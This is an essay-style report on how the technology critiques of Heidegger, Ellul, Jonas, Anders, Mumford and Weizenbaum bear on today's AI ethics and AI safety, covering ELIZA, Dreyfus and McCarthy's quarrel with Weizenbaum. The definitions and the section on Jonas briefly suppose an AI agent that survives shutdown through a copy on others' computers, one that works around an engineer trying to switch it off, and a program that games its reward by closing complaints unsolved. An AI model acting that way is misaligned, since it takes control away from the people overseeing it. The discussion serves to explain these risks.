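# Heidegger, Ellul, Jonas, Anders, Mumford and Weizenbaum in today's writing on AI ethics and AI safety

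## Six critics of technology and two fields that write about AI

Between 1954 and 1979 six writers in Europe and the United States argued that modern technology was slipping out of human judgement or control. Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas were German philosophers. Jacques Ellul taught law in Bordeaux, Lewis Mumford wrote about buildings and cities in New York, and Joseph Weizenbaum programmed computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Only Weizenbaum built anything that people would now call artificial intelligence, but writers on AI have gone back to all six for their arguments or, in some cases, for little more than a famous phrase.

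Most of those people belong to one of two fields. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms and fairness of AI systems and the power of those who build them. AI safety is research on preventing accidents and catastrophes from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

The six critics never formed a school. They disagreed about what was getting out of control, and each began with a different subject, such as the atomic bomb, the factory system, a habit of thought or the computer laboratory.

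### The critics and their questions

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) made his name with *Being and Time* (1927), but writers on AI mostly use a much shorter and later text, the essay "The Question Concerning Technology", published in 1954 and translated into English in 1977. In it he argued that the essence of modern technology lies in what he called enframing, the modern way in which everything shows up as something to be ordered and used, rather than in machines. Sanderson (2025), in *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, points out that Heidegger was already citing the phrase "human resources" as evidence of this in 1954.

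Heidegger's politics bear on two of the other five critics, Anders and Jonas, who were both Jewish and had studied with him in the 1920s. Both left Germany in 1933. Freiburg University elected Heidegger rector in April of that year, a few months after Hitler became chancellor, and he joined the Nazi Party on 1 May. He resigned as rector a year later but stayed in the party until the regime fell, and the French military government then barred him from teaching until 1949. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Martin Heidegger*, scholars still dispute what his Nazism and anti-Semitism mean for his philosophy.

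Günther Anders (1902–1992), who was born Günther Stern and took Anders as a pen name, studied under Heidegger and was the first husband of Hannah Arendt, another of Heidegger's students. He fled to Paris, moved to the United States three years later, and settled in Vienna in 1950, where he became a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons. His main book, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, came out in 1956, with a second volume in 1980. The atomic bomb led him to ask how people can know that they are able to destroy everything and feel so little about it. His answer was the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. The first complete English translation of the first volume, Christopher John Müller's *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared in December 2025. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) describes Anders as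 long neglected in the English-speaking world.

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) studied with Heidegger at Marburg. He went to Jerusalem in 1933, served in the British Army during the war, and taught philosophy at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1951. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Hans Jonas* lists Heidegger's sympathy for Nazism among the things that drove Jonas to develop a philosophy against modern nihilism. His most relevant book for this report is *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984). In it, he asked what people owe to future generations now that nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering can permanently damage the conditions for human life. Part of his answer is the heuristics of fear, the rule that imagining a feared loss shows what must be protected, and that bad forecasts should outweigh good ones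 when everything is at stake.

Jonas and Anders met as students in a seminar that the philosopher Edmund Husserl gave at Freiburg, and they stayed friends for life. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, cites letters showing that Jonas, before publishing a book of essays in 1974, apologised to Anders for coming too close to his arguments. Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father. The letters show that Jonas saw the resemblance, but they cannot settle how much of his 1979 book he owed to Anders.

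Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a historian of legal institutions and a Protestant lay theologian who spent nearly all his career in Bordeaux. In 1940 the collaborationist Vichy government dismissed him from his university post as the son of a foreigner, and he spent the war farming and working for the Resistance. Karl Marx had taught him to look for the force that drives a whole society. But Ellul thought capitalist and Soviet economies were run with much the same aim, more industry at any cost, so he asked what had replaced capitalism as the decisive force.

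Ellul used the word "technique" for all methods rationally arrived at and aimed at the greatest efficiency in any field, with machines being only one part. He claimed that technique had become autonomous and developed by its own criterion of efficiency, no longer by human ends. *La Technique* appeared in 1954 and John Wilkinson's English translation, *The Technological Society*, in 1964. Aldous Huxley had recommended the book in California, and it made Ellul far better known on American campuses than his other work had.

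Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) wrote in English and had no degree. Tuberculosis had forced him to leave college, and he liked to say that New York was his university. He was architecture critic of the *New Yorker* for more than thirty years. His early history of machines, *Technics and Civilization* (1934), was hopeful. Then his son died in the war in 1944, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and an arms race followed. Loeb recounts in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* that by 1959 Mumford was calling the 1934 book "something of a museum piece".

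Mumford replaced it with *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes (1967 and 1970). He wanted to explain why technical progress had so often served power and war, and he thought this had begun some five thousand years before the steam engine. He used the term "megamachine" for a centrally directed organisation whose working parts are human beings. The crews that built the pyramids were an early example. Mitcham and Briggle note in *Mumford, Lewis* that he saw authority in the modern megamachine as lying in the system itself, no longer with an absolute ruler.

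Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) left Berlin with his parents in 1936. He worked on General Electric's computer system for a bank before MIT hired him in 1963. Three years later he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a typist's sentences into questions. The program did not understand what people typed, and Weizenbaum was shocked to find them confiding in it at length. People's tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its output resembles conversation is now called the ELIZA effect. In 1972 he took two years' leave to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), about which decisions people should keep from computers, however capable the computers become. He consulted Mumford while writing it, and Mumford encouraged him, according to The Independent's obituary, *Professor Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008). That is the clearest personal link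 between the older critics and the people making AI.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the formation of AI ethics and AI safety as fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI systems in practice. They trace both fields back to technology ethics, the sociology of science and technology, and safety engineering. The oldest work they cite for this ancestry dates from 1984, by which time all six critics had published their main books.

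AI ethics grew out of research on what algorithms do to the people subject to them, and it gained force as systems already in use did visible damage. Someone in this field might ask whether a program that screens job applicants turns away more women than men, who profits from the program, and whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

AI safety began with questions further from daily life. Its founding texts include work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more intelligent than people, and much of its vocabulary comes from that work. Someone in this field might ask whether a very capable model could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Four of the field's terms recur throughout the debate.

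- **Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service program for every complaint it closes, and the program learns to close complaints without solving them. That program is misaligned. Some authors also apply the word to institutions, and call a market or a government aligned when it serves human interests.
- **Agentic AI** refers to systems that take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Asked about a trip, a simple chatbot describes some flights; an agent compares the fares, buys the ticket and enters the dates in a calendar.
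- **Loss of control** is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or the social systems that depend on AI. If engineers switch off an agent and it carries on from a copy that it has placed on somebody else's computers, they have lost control of it.
- An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pathogen capable of killing everyone poses one. A war that kills millions, and from which the survivors recover, falls outside the definition.

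The definition of loss of control covers two quite different fears. One is that an AI agent will resist being switched off, which requires it to be pursuing some goal. The other is that a society will become unable to do without its AI systems, leaving nobody in a position to change course even though every system obeys instructions. Much of AI safety started from the first fear, while Ellul and Mumford wrote about societies roughly like the one in the second.

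The fields also differ over what counts as evidence. AI safety relies on technical work, including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and experiments on the models themselves. AI ethics makes more use of interviews, work with affected communities and other qualitative methods. Bo and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common practice that uses thousands of human judgements as a signal for the model without studying the raters. When the same team surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17, those with a technical background tended to value research on human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The team recruited mainly through one conference meant to bring the two communities together, so the divide among researchers more widely may well be larger.

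Other counts give similar results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. In 59 of the remaining 163 papers, researchers tried to connect the two sets of problems, and in 32 they tried to discredit the opposing camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scoring cannot distinguish refusing to discuss it from not mentioning it, so the 95.4% figure is weaker evidence of hostility than it sounds. Someone writing about biased speech recognition, for example, may simply have no reason to bring up human extinction.

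In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg (2025) found that over 80% of co-authorships are within either AI safety or AI ethics.

Some critics are also hostile to AI safety because of its ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They say these ties have made the field uniform and unwilling to listen to outsiders. AI safety has since widened to cover governance and how organisations fail. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two literatures share several complaints, including a lack of transparency and inadequate governance.

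### The critics in late 2026

By December 2026, AI agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. They work singly or in large groups, and people check only part of what they do. Ten years ago, mainly a small circle of researchers discussed loss of control. Now laboratories discuss it in their own publications, and governments and legislators discuss it in public. Readers can therefore compare a claim from 1954 or 1976 about machines escaping human judgement with something definite, which they couldn't do for most of the time since it was made.

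Old books can be very persuasive about new machines, partly because readers themselves connect the books' claims to those machines. It helps to ask what each critic wrote, then how writers on AI have interpreted it, and then whether the claim holds for existing systems.

The texts need checking because the best-known versions of these critics' ideas are misleading. Translators turned Ellul's *technique* into "technology", and AU Press' *Technique and Control* traces basic misunderstandings of his theory to that choice. In his sense, an advertising campaign or a personnel procedure is technique, whether or not it involves a machine. Heidegger feared that people would lose the ability to see the world as anything but a stock of resources. He often appears in lists of people who warned about dangerous technology, but Sanderson finds no sign that nuclear annihilation or the loss of jobs to automation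 would have been his main concern.

Some present-day uses of the critics distort them, in some cases for commercial reasons. The publisher of Anders's book calls it "eerily predictive" of current debates on artificial intelligence, in a description reprinted in Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025). Dawsey admires Anders but warns that his relevance "cannot simply be taken for granted". He particularly doubts that a theory of technology can leave out who owns the machines and what the owners earn from them.

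Some of the critics' claims are false of present systems. According to Loeb, Mumford believed that a computer could follow a program but could not invent a new one, and AI agents now write new programs every day. Other claims do not depend on what machines can do. Weizenbaum doubted that anyone would ever build a truly intelligent machine, but he also held that people should not hand over their decisions to one even if somebody did.

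## 1950 to 1980: what the critics wrote about computers

Weizenbaum wrote a book about computers. The other five critics wrote about them too, in passages that get far less attention than their general remarks on technology. They had in mind machines that filled a room and mostly did arithmetic, and also a new science called cybernetics. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced that word to the public in 1948 as a name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field's central idea was feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to correct its next one. A thermostat works this way, and so does a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship.

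### Whether a machine can have a purpose

Jonas published a critique of cybernetics in 1953 and reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He objected to the claim, which Wiener and his colleagues made openly, that feedback explained purposeful behaviour in general, but he did not dispute their engineering. If they were right, a torpedo chasing a ship and a dog chasing a rabbit would differ in their materials and complexity but not in kind. In a draft paper, *Naturalized Teleology*, the philosopher Carl Sachs quotes Jonas as saying that their theory would be the first unified account of matter and mind since Aristotelianism.

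Jonas's argument starts from the difference between serving a purpose and having one. If a human pilot steers a torpedo from inside, she wants to hit the ship, and the torpedo is her instrument. A device could replace her by detecting the ship, comparing its position with the torpedo's heading and moving the rudder. Jonas held that this replacement creates no new purpose, and that the aim still belongs to the people who launched the torpedo. The device is one more mechanical part, and it would be strange if the torpedo as a whole acquired an aim that none of its parts has.

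Cyberneticists thought a target-seeking torpedo differed from a clock, which runs in an orderly way without heading for any final state, and from a gun, which a person can fire at random. The torpedo turns when the ship turns, so the goal seems to be part of its performance. Jonas could accept that description and still deny that this gave the torpedo a purpose, because he held that a thing has a purpose only if something matters to it, through a need, a concern or an interest.

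A thermostat has no purpose of its own. When set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on at 19. If somebody turns the dial down to 10, it lets the room go cold just as reliably and is not harmed. A torpedo is an even less likely example of a machine with its own purpose, since it destroys itself when it hits its target.

Jonas thought that needs begin with metabolism. Fuel passes through an engine without becoming part of it, but food becomes part of the body that eats it. A living thing keeps its form by constantly replacing its matter, so it does not depend on the particular matter it contains at any moment, but it must keep finding more or die. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". On his account, even a bacterium has something to lose, and food matters to it although nobody designed it to want food.

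A company might tell a present-day AI agent to repair a program until it passes its tests. The agent reads the code, forms a plan, makes a change, and tries something else when the tests fail. Along the way it sets intermediate goals that nobody listed. This feedback is much richer than the torpedo's, and the picture of a pilot and her instrument no longer fits very well. But Jonas's criterion was need, and being clever doesn't give the agent needs. If the company cancels the job halfway, the agent is no worse off. It doesn't need feeding between jobs, and a stored copy will run as well next year as it does today, whereas a dead bacterium can't be restarted. So by Jonas's criterion the agent has no purposes of its own. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing time or be deleted would look a little more like an organism, but Jonas would presumably have answered that somebody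 had imposed that condition from outside.

The strength of the argument depends largely on whether having a purpose requires having a need. A cyberneticist can reject that premise and define purpose by behaviour, in which case the dispute is partly about what "purpose" means.

Sachs agrees with Jonas that feedback is not enough to account for the purposes of living things, but he thinks another kind of mechanism can. He draws on recent work in theoretical biology, which describes an organism as a set of structures that maintain one another while matter and energy flow through the whole. For example, the heart keeps the blood moving, and the blood keeps the heart alive. A feedback loop steers a torpedo that somebody else built, whereas an organism's structures keep producing the organism. If this is right, Jonas was wrong to think that purpose lies beyond mechanical explanation, and a machine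 organised this way might have purposes, though today's agents are not organised this way.

Jonas also argued from experience. "Life can only be known by life", he wrote, meaning that people recognise need in a lion or a maple tree because they know it from their own bodies. This explains why people are confident that lions have needs, but it does less to settle whether machines do. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The meaning of life*, treats Jonas's biology as fundamental to present thinking about life, above all for its objections to reductive science. Hverven (2021) finds its influence on cognitive science mainly among enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity of living bodies.

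A machine without purposes can still be dangerous. A torpedo can sink a ship whether or not anything matters to the torpedo. Someone worried about AI can therefore accept all of Jonas's premises and reply that an agent is dangerous if it steers towards an outcome, corrects for whatever gets in the way and has the means to do damage. Suppose an engineer tries to switch off the agent that is repairing the program. If the agent's planning treats the shutdown as another obstacle to passing the tests, it may work around the engineer as it would work around a bug, even without any wish to survive.

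I think this reply succeeds.

Jonas's narrower point still matters. Nobody should assume that an AI system will want to live just because animals do.

Jonas's distinction also doesn't cover misaligned AI agents. The torpedo has no purpose of its own, but it serves somebody else's. A misaligned program, like the one that closes complaints without solving them, steers towards something its owners never wanted. By Jonas's standard, it has no purpose of its own, and it doesn't serve theirs either.

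### Handing over the decision

If machines have no purposes, the people who use them are responsible for the results. Anders expected people to use machines to avoid that responsibility. His example, in the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), was General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War.

Accounts of the passage differ. In Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, MacArthur himself feeds data into a computer to find out whether the United States should intervene in Korea. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* says the general lost his strategic decisions to an "electronic brain". The second version is closer to what Anders wrote and suits his argument better, because the machine replaces the commander instead of advising him. Neither account offers evidence that a computer decided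 anything in Korea. Anders deliberately exaggerated as a method, so the story is safer to treat as an illustration than as military history.

Anders wrote that the machine's operators gave it only data that "did not offer any resistance to quantification" (in the English translation that Fuchs quotes), so dead people and ruined countries entered the calculation as profit or loss.

Anders returned to the subject in the same volume's chapter on the atomic bomb. There he called computers "oracle machines", which hum away and take over responsibility while people stand by, half grateful and half triumphant, and wash their hands of it. Felix Maschewski and Anna-Verena Nosthoff quote the passage in *Günther Anders aktuell* (Dries, 2018), a special issue of the journal *Behemoth*. They also quote Anders's remark that such machines turn what a person ought to do into something merely "correct", as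 a move in chess is correct, so that a forbidden act becomes a bad move.

His point about numbers is dated, because language models take in letters, testimony and moral arguments. A commander could now type in an ethical objection and get a fluent discussion of it. Much of Fuchs's own case depends on what machines can do, because it rests on the claim that they cannot make moral judgements at all. The remark about washing one's hands doesn't depend on their abilities, since a commander who follows an excellent recommendation has still given the order. A recommendation that comes with reasons may also be easier to hide behind than a bare number. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies the same passage to AI systems that help decide job applications and matters of life and death.

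By the second volume, in 1980, Anders expected computers to become smaller, quieter, connected and almost invisible, and therefore more powerful. He also wrote of the machines' "dream" of growing together into one total machine. Dries insists that Anders meant it literally when he described technology as an actor in history. That is surprising from a friend of Jonas, who denied that a torpedo has even the aim of hitting a ship. Anders's account of responsibility doesn't depend on this claim, because people can use a machine to evade responsibility even if it has no drives.

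Mumford came to a similar worry about decisions by thinking about political power. Loeb reports that in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, he accepted that the computer could be useful as long as the people using it kept their heads and made the final decision themselves. He thought the enthusiasm for computers was overdone and pointed to the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 moon landing. In an earlier volume, he jokingly called the computer "a gigantic octopus, fed with symbols instead of crabs".

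But the book also has a much grander passage, in which the new megamachine has an electronic "Divine King", the Central Computer. Carroll (1999), in a message to the nettime mailing list, quotes more of the passage, and there the computer is the earthly representative of the Sun God. Mumford had explained earlier in the book that the Sun God was "the symbol of centralized power". So the computer represents a central authority and watches people on its behalf, though the description of the Divine King on its own sounds like a prediction that machines will seize power. Mumford imagined the computer recording every action and conversation, and perhaps in time every dream and thought, until no disobedience could go unpunished.

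Mumford wrote more plainly in a letter to his friend Frederic Osborn that once the system was in place, people's whole lives "would be in the hands of those who control the system". He also said that this future was possible but not determined. These passages describe surveillance and obedience on behalf of people who already hold power, which is a different concern from an AI system escaping its makers.

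### One language and one network

Heidegger's best-known comment on computers comes from an interview he gave *Der Spiegel* in September 1966, on condition that it appear only after his death. It was published in 1976. When the interviewers asked what was taking the place of philosophy, he answered, "Cybernetics."

When Heidegger said in the interview that cybernetics had taken philosophy's place, he was talking about the sciences, not about thinking machines. He believed that the sciences had taken over philosophy's work and that cybernetics would give them a common language, in which a researcher could describe a cell, a factory or a conversation as a process of control and information. The philosopher Howard Caygill thinks Heidegger had settled on this view well before the interview. Heidegger also said in the interview that photographs of the Earth taken from space had shocked him, and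 Caygill asks whether the shock disturbed his thinking or merely confirmed it. Jonas and Heidegger both saw cybernetics as a rival to philosophy, but Jonas examined its argument. Heidegger, at least in the interview, only said that it had replaced philosophy, so anyone who quotes the remark as a warning about AI has to supply most of the reasoning.

Ellul thought the computer was doing to technique what Heidegger thought cybernetics was doing to the sciences. He opened *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980), first published in French in 1977, by declaring that the "technological society" he had described twenty-five years earlier was now a stage of the past and that technology had "become a system". The parts of a system depend on one another. According to *The Technological System*, a chapter on the book in AU Press's *Technique and Control*, this means nobody can modify one technology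 without repercussions for many other objects and methods.

According to Kirkus Reviews, Ellul believed that the computer held the system together by joining different technologies. For example, an airline, a bank and a police force each had efficient methods long before they had computers. Once all three keep records that the others' machines can read, a missed payment can cancel a ticket and a ticket can alert the police, without anyone having to plan the whole combination. Ellul's claim about computers is more specific than his older claim that technique is autonomous, and it is easier to check.

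The AU Press chapter observes that Ellul played down the role of governments and companies in pushing innovation along. The computer is an awkward case for him, since the Allied armies wanted it for artillery calculations and the US Department of Defense later paid for the network that became the internet.

The Kirkus reviewer also reports Ellul as saying that people are left with only the either-or choices that computers recognise. His example was a woman deciding whether to have an abortion, who would face a technical option to take or leave instead of a moral question. The review may condense his argument, but as reported it jumps from how computers store data, in ones and zeros, to what kinds of question people can ask with their help. Today's language models will discuss open moral questions at length.

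Ellul's claim about joining systems has lasted much better. In 1977 engineers had to make two systems compatible before they could link them. An AI agent can now read a firm's email, look up its stock and place an order on a supplier's website, using programs that nobody designed to work together.

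## 1965 to 1986: Dreyfus and Weizenbaum argue with AI researchers

Weizenbaum and Hubert Dreyfus worked at MIT and, unlike Heidegger, Anders, Mumford and Ellul, had to defend what they wrote about computers to the people who built them. Weizenbaum's colleagues took his book as an attack on their field. Dreyfus, an American philosopher who taught Heidegger's work, argued with AI researchers for more than twenty years about what computers could do. He isn't one of the six critics in this report, but he did more than anyone else to bring Heidegger into arguments about AI.

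In 1965 Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Many AI researchers at MIT then avoided being seen with him. Weizenbaum disagreed with much of what Dreyfus wrote but thought avoiding him was childish, and later recalled making a point of having lunch with him.

### How ELIZA worked

In 1962, before he created ELIZA, Weizenbaum published a short article about a program that played gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. He was then at General Electric. The program's strategy was simple, but he noted that it kept up a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" (quoted in Shrager 2024, *ELIZA Reinterpreted*). In the same article, he wrote sarcastically that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and that the programmer's success equals the percentage of people fooled multiplied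 by the time they take to catch on. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and chatbots, reprints this formula.

ELIZA (1966) did very well by that measure. The program handled only the mechanics of conversation, and a separate script supplied the replies. The famous script, DOCTOR, parodied a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without losing the patient's confidence. If a psychiatrist says "tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco", the patient doesn't conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of it.

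In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, which The Guardian (2023) reprinted, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and the program prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The program produces this reply in four steps.

1. **Keyword.** The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary. It finds no keyword before the comma, so it drops "Well". Then it finds "my", which is a keyword.
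2. **Substitution.** It replaces "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. **Decomposition rule.** The script lists patterns for cutting up sentences that contain this keyword. One pattern fits any sentence with "your" in it and splits the sentence into whatever comes before "your", the word itself, and whatever comes after. Here nothing comes before it, and "boyfriend made you come here" comes after.
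4. **Reassembly rule.** Each pattern has a list of templates for replies. The first template for this one is "YOUR" followed by the last part of the sentence, and the program prints the result.

The next time a sentence fits this pattern, the program uses the next template and prints "WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR", followed by the last part of the new sentence. Keywords also have ranks. "Everybody" outranks "I", so a sentence that contains both can get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of", because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind. If the program finds no keyword, it can print something like "Please go on". Nothing in the program represents a boyfriend, and someone who typed "my gearbox made me come here" would get a reply of the same form.

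Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to be a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret each other, not a chatbot. The title of Weizenbaum's 1966 article supports this reading by describing ELIZA as a program "for the study" of communication between man and machine. After seeing how readily people confided in it, Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was horrified when psychiatrists then began to discuss using such programs in place of human therapists.

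### Judgement and calculation

Weizenbaum subtitled *Computer Power and Human Reason* *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculation gets from given information to an answer by following rules, while judgment requires a person to settle what matters in the case at hand, which no rule can settle in advance. Weizenbaum used "deciding" for what a program can do and "choosing" for what requires judgment.

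When a court has to sentence a young thief, a program can find similar cases and return the average sentence, but a judge can ask whether that average would be just for this thief, and she must face him when she passes sentence. Weizenbaum took this contrast between calculating and judging partly from Hannah Arendt, who wrote that American policy-makers in the Vietnam years "did not judge; they calculated".

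Weizenbaum wrote that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, much as they could flip coins, and might sometimes be correct. But they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His reason was that people learn about other people by growing up among them, with a body and a family, while a computer acquires its knowledge in some other way. He concluded that a computer's intelligence, however great, must remain alien to ours in some human affairs.

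In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan summarized the book as an argument in three steps. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot capture all of human experience. Therefore it is wrong to put computers in charge of human affairs. Buchanan agreed that the issue was serious but thought the first step too simple, because elections treat voters as anonymous units and voters want them to.

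The claim about understanding has also become harder to defend in practice. Language models have learned from people's many descriptions of their lives, and they can explain a thief's shame better than some judges could. Weizenbaum could reply that reading about shame isn't the same as having felt it. But he can object to an automated judge without winning that argument, because a defendant can reasonably demand to be sentenced by someone answerable for the decision, even if a machine would have chosen the same sentence.

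Weizenbaum also named kinds of work he thought researchers should give up altogether. He called it obscene to connect animal brains to computers, and he opposed using a computer where a human relationship requires "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He also wanted researchers to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. Buchanan answered that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects, including work on energy and transport. He was right, because Weizenbaum's rule would also have ruled out developing the telephone.

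### Programs that no one understands

The book's ninth chapter is about programs too complicated for anyone to understand. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), published earlier in *Science*, had already made an argument on this subject by contrasting two ways of building a large program. Dendral, a chemistry program, and Mathlab, a mathematics program, were based on explicit theories. A user who thought Mathlab's answer was wrong, and could rule out a programming error, could argue about the mathematics.

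Many government and military programs had no such theory behind them. Programmers had patched pieces together until they worked. Weizenbaum's examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's computer war games. Teams wrote these programs over many years, and by the time they came into use, most of the original programmers had left and no single person or small group could say how they worked.

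Weizenbaum argued that when nobody understands a computer system, the institutions using it end up making decisions by criteria that nobody can state. They also lose the ability to change the system, because altering one part will probably break the rest, and by then too many people depend on it to throw it away. "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", he wrote. When his father settled arguments by announcing "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree, but he thought the Pentagon's systems had no author to disagree with.

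Anders had described people who hide behind a machine to avoid blame. Weizenbaum's account is more worrying because in it responsibility can disappear without anyone trying to escape it. He credited Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine's behaviour only after it had finished its task, too late for criticism to help.

Language models are an extreme case of the incomprehensible programs Weizenbaum described. Somebody had once understood each line of the Pentagon's programs, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a language model. An automatic training process adjusted them until the output was good enough. Weizenbaum thought that even huge systems could be comprehensible if they were models of very robust theories. Nobody has such a theory for language models, and this part of his argument has held up better than anything else in the book.

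His prediction that such systems would become impossible to modify has proved less accurate. Developers regularly retrain their models and change how they behave, but they find it much harder to change one behaviour and be sure that the others have stayed the same.

Buchanan's remedy was a program that could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and managers willing to overrule it. He had worked on Dendral, so he knew this was possible in some cases. The remedy works less well for a language model, which will write out reasons for an answer, but those reasons are more output from the same process and may not match what produced the answer.

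The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) disputes the lesson Weizenbaum drew from his program ELIZA. In his reading, ELIZA shows that the computer is powerless and that everything it did came from Weizenbaum's skill as a programmer. That is true of ELIZA, since anyone with the script can predict its replies, but not of the patchwork systems, which are the stronger basis for Weizenbaum's case.

### McCarthy's review

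John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a furious review of Weizenbaum's book in 1976. He attributed the book to "new left" ideology and a struggle over academic jobs at MIT, and listed what he took to be its five main points. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) accepted only one of these as a main point, that there are tasks people should not program computers to do. He called the remark about MIT "bizarre and absurd". Nothing in the exchange suggests that the politics or the jobs affected whether his argument was sound.

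McCarthy had accused Weizenbaum of claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum responded by quoting page 210 of his book, where he saw "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence. Weizenbaum was right about this. In the shorter version of his review, which *Physics Today* printed in January 1977, McCarthy acknowledged that the book set no limit on what problems computers could solve, except those that required understanding people.

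McCarthy was right that machines would become far more capable, but wrong about how. Spectrum Computing's *Idle Worship*, a magazine review of the British edition, quotes him as saying that only the lack of a "sufficiently powerful logical calculus" had prevented researchers from formalising every aspect of the real world, and that he was working on it. The systems that now discuss almost any subject learned to do so from text, without that calculus.

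Weizenbaum was less convincing on whether critics must give reasons for their objections. Some biologists had called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and he asked why they felt they had to explain themselves. McCarthy attacked the passage, and so did Buchanan, who was generally more sympathetic to the book. Buchanan asked how the public and legislators can make informed decisions if scientists don't give reasons for stopping or continuing their work. His question has no good answer. The passage is the weakest in the book, because anyone who wants a pause in dangerous research has to persuade people who don't already share their horror.

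McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less about psychotherapy than their language suggested. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured patients. Weizenbaum replied that cutting into the front of the brain also "cures" certain disorders, and that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects. He said this would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". McCarthy wanted people to discuss such proposals in terms of costs and benefits, without words like "obscene". But Weizenbaum's objection was itself about a cost, though one that is very hard to measure. McCarthy also thought a public debate premature, because no program in 1976 could do psychiatry. That reason no longer holds, now that people discuss their troubles with chatbots every day.

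Weizenbaum had a mixed record as a forecaster. In 1972 he asked whether organisations would use speech recognition mainly to spy on private conversations. Defending himself against McCarthy, he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the US National Security Agency was already intercepting cables and telexes and sorting them by computer. He had good reason to expect spying, but most people now use speech recognition to dictate messages, caption videos and talk to their phones.

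The physicist Daniel Greenberger joined the argument in *Book-review complaint* (1977), telling the editors of *Physics Today* that asking McCarthy to review a book that criticised him was letting "the wolf tend the sheep". He also pointed out that Weizenbaum had accused AI researchers of bad science as well as bad morals. According to Greenberger, these researchers began by denying that people had any qualities a computer couldn't model, so no fact about people could ever count against them.

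The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, another of Dendral's developers, also wrote a review. In September Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that Lederberg (1976) seemed to have revised it partly in response to his comments. Weizenbaum added that McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his own review.

### Dreyfus and the early Heidegger

When Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), most AI researchers wrote down facts and rules in symbols and had the computer apply the rules to the facts. In the book, he argued that this approach rested on assumptions nobody had justified, including that the mind itself works by applying rules to symbols and that people could state everything they know as rules.

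Dreyfus drew his alternative from Heidegger's *Being and Time*. In Heidegger's example, a carpenter picks up a hammer and uses it without first seeing a wooden handle with a metal head and working out what it is for. The hammer makes sense to her because of the nails, the boards, the house and the people who will live in it. Heidegger called this web of uses and purposes a world, and for him being in a world meant knowing one's way around it.

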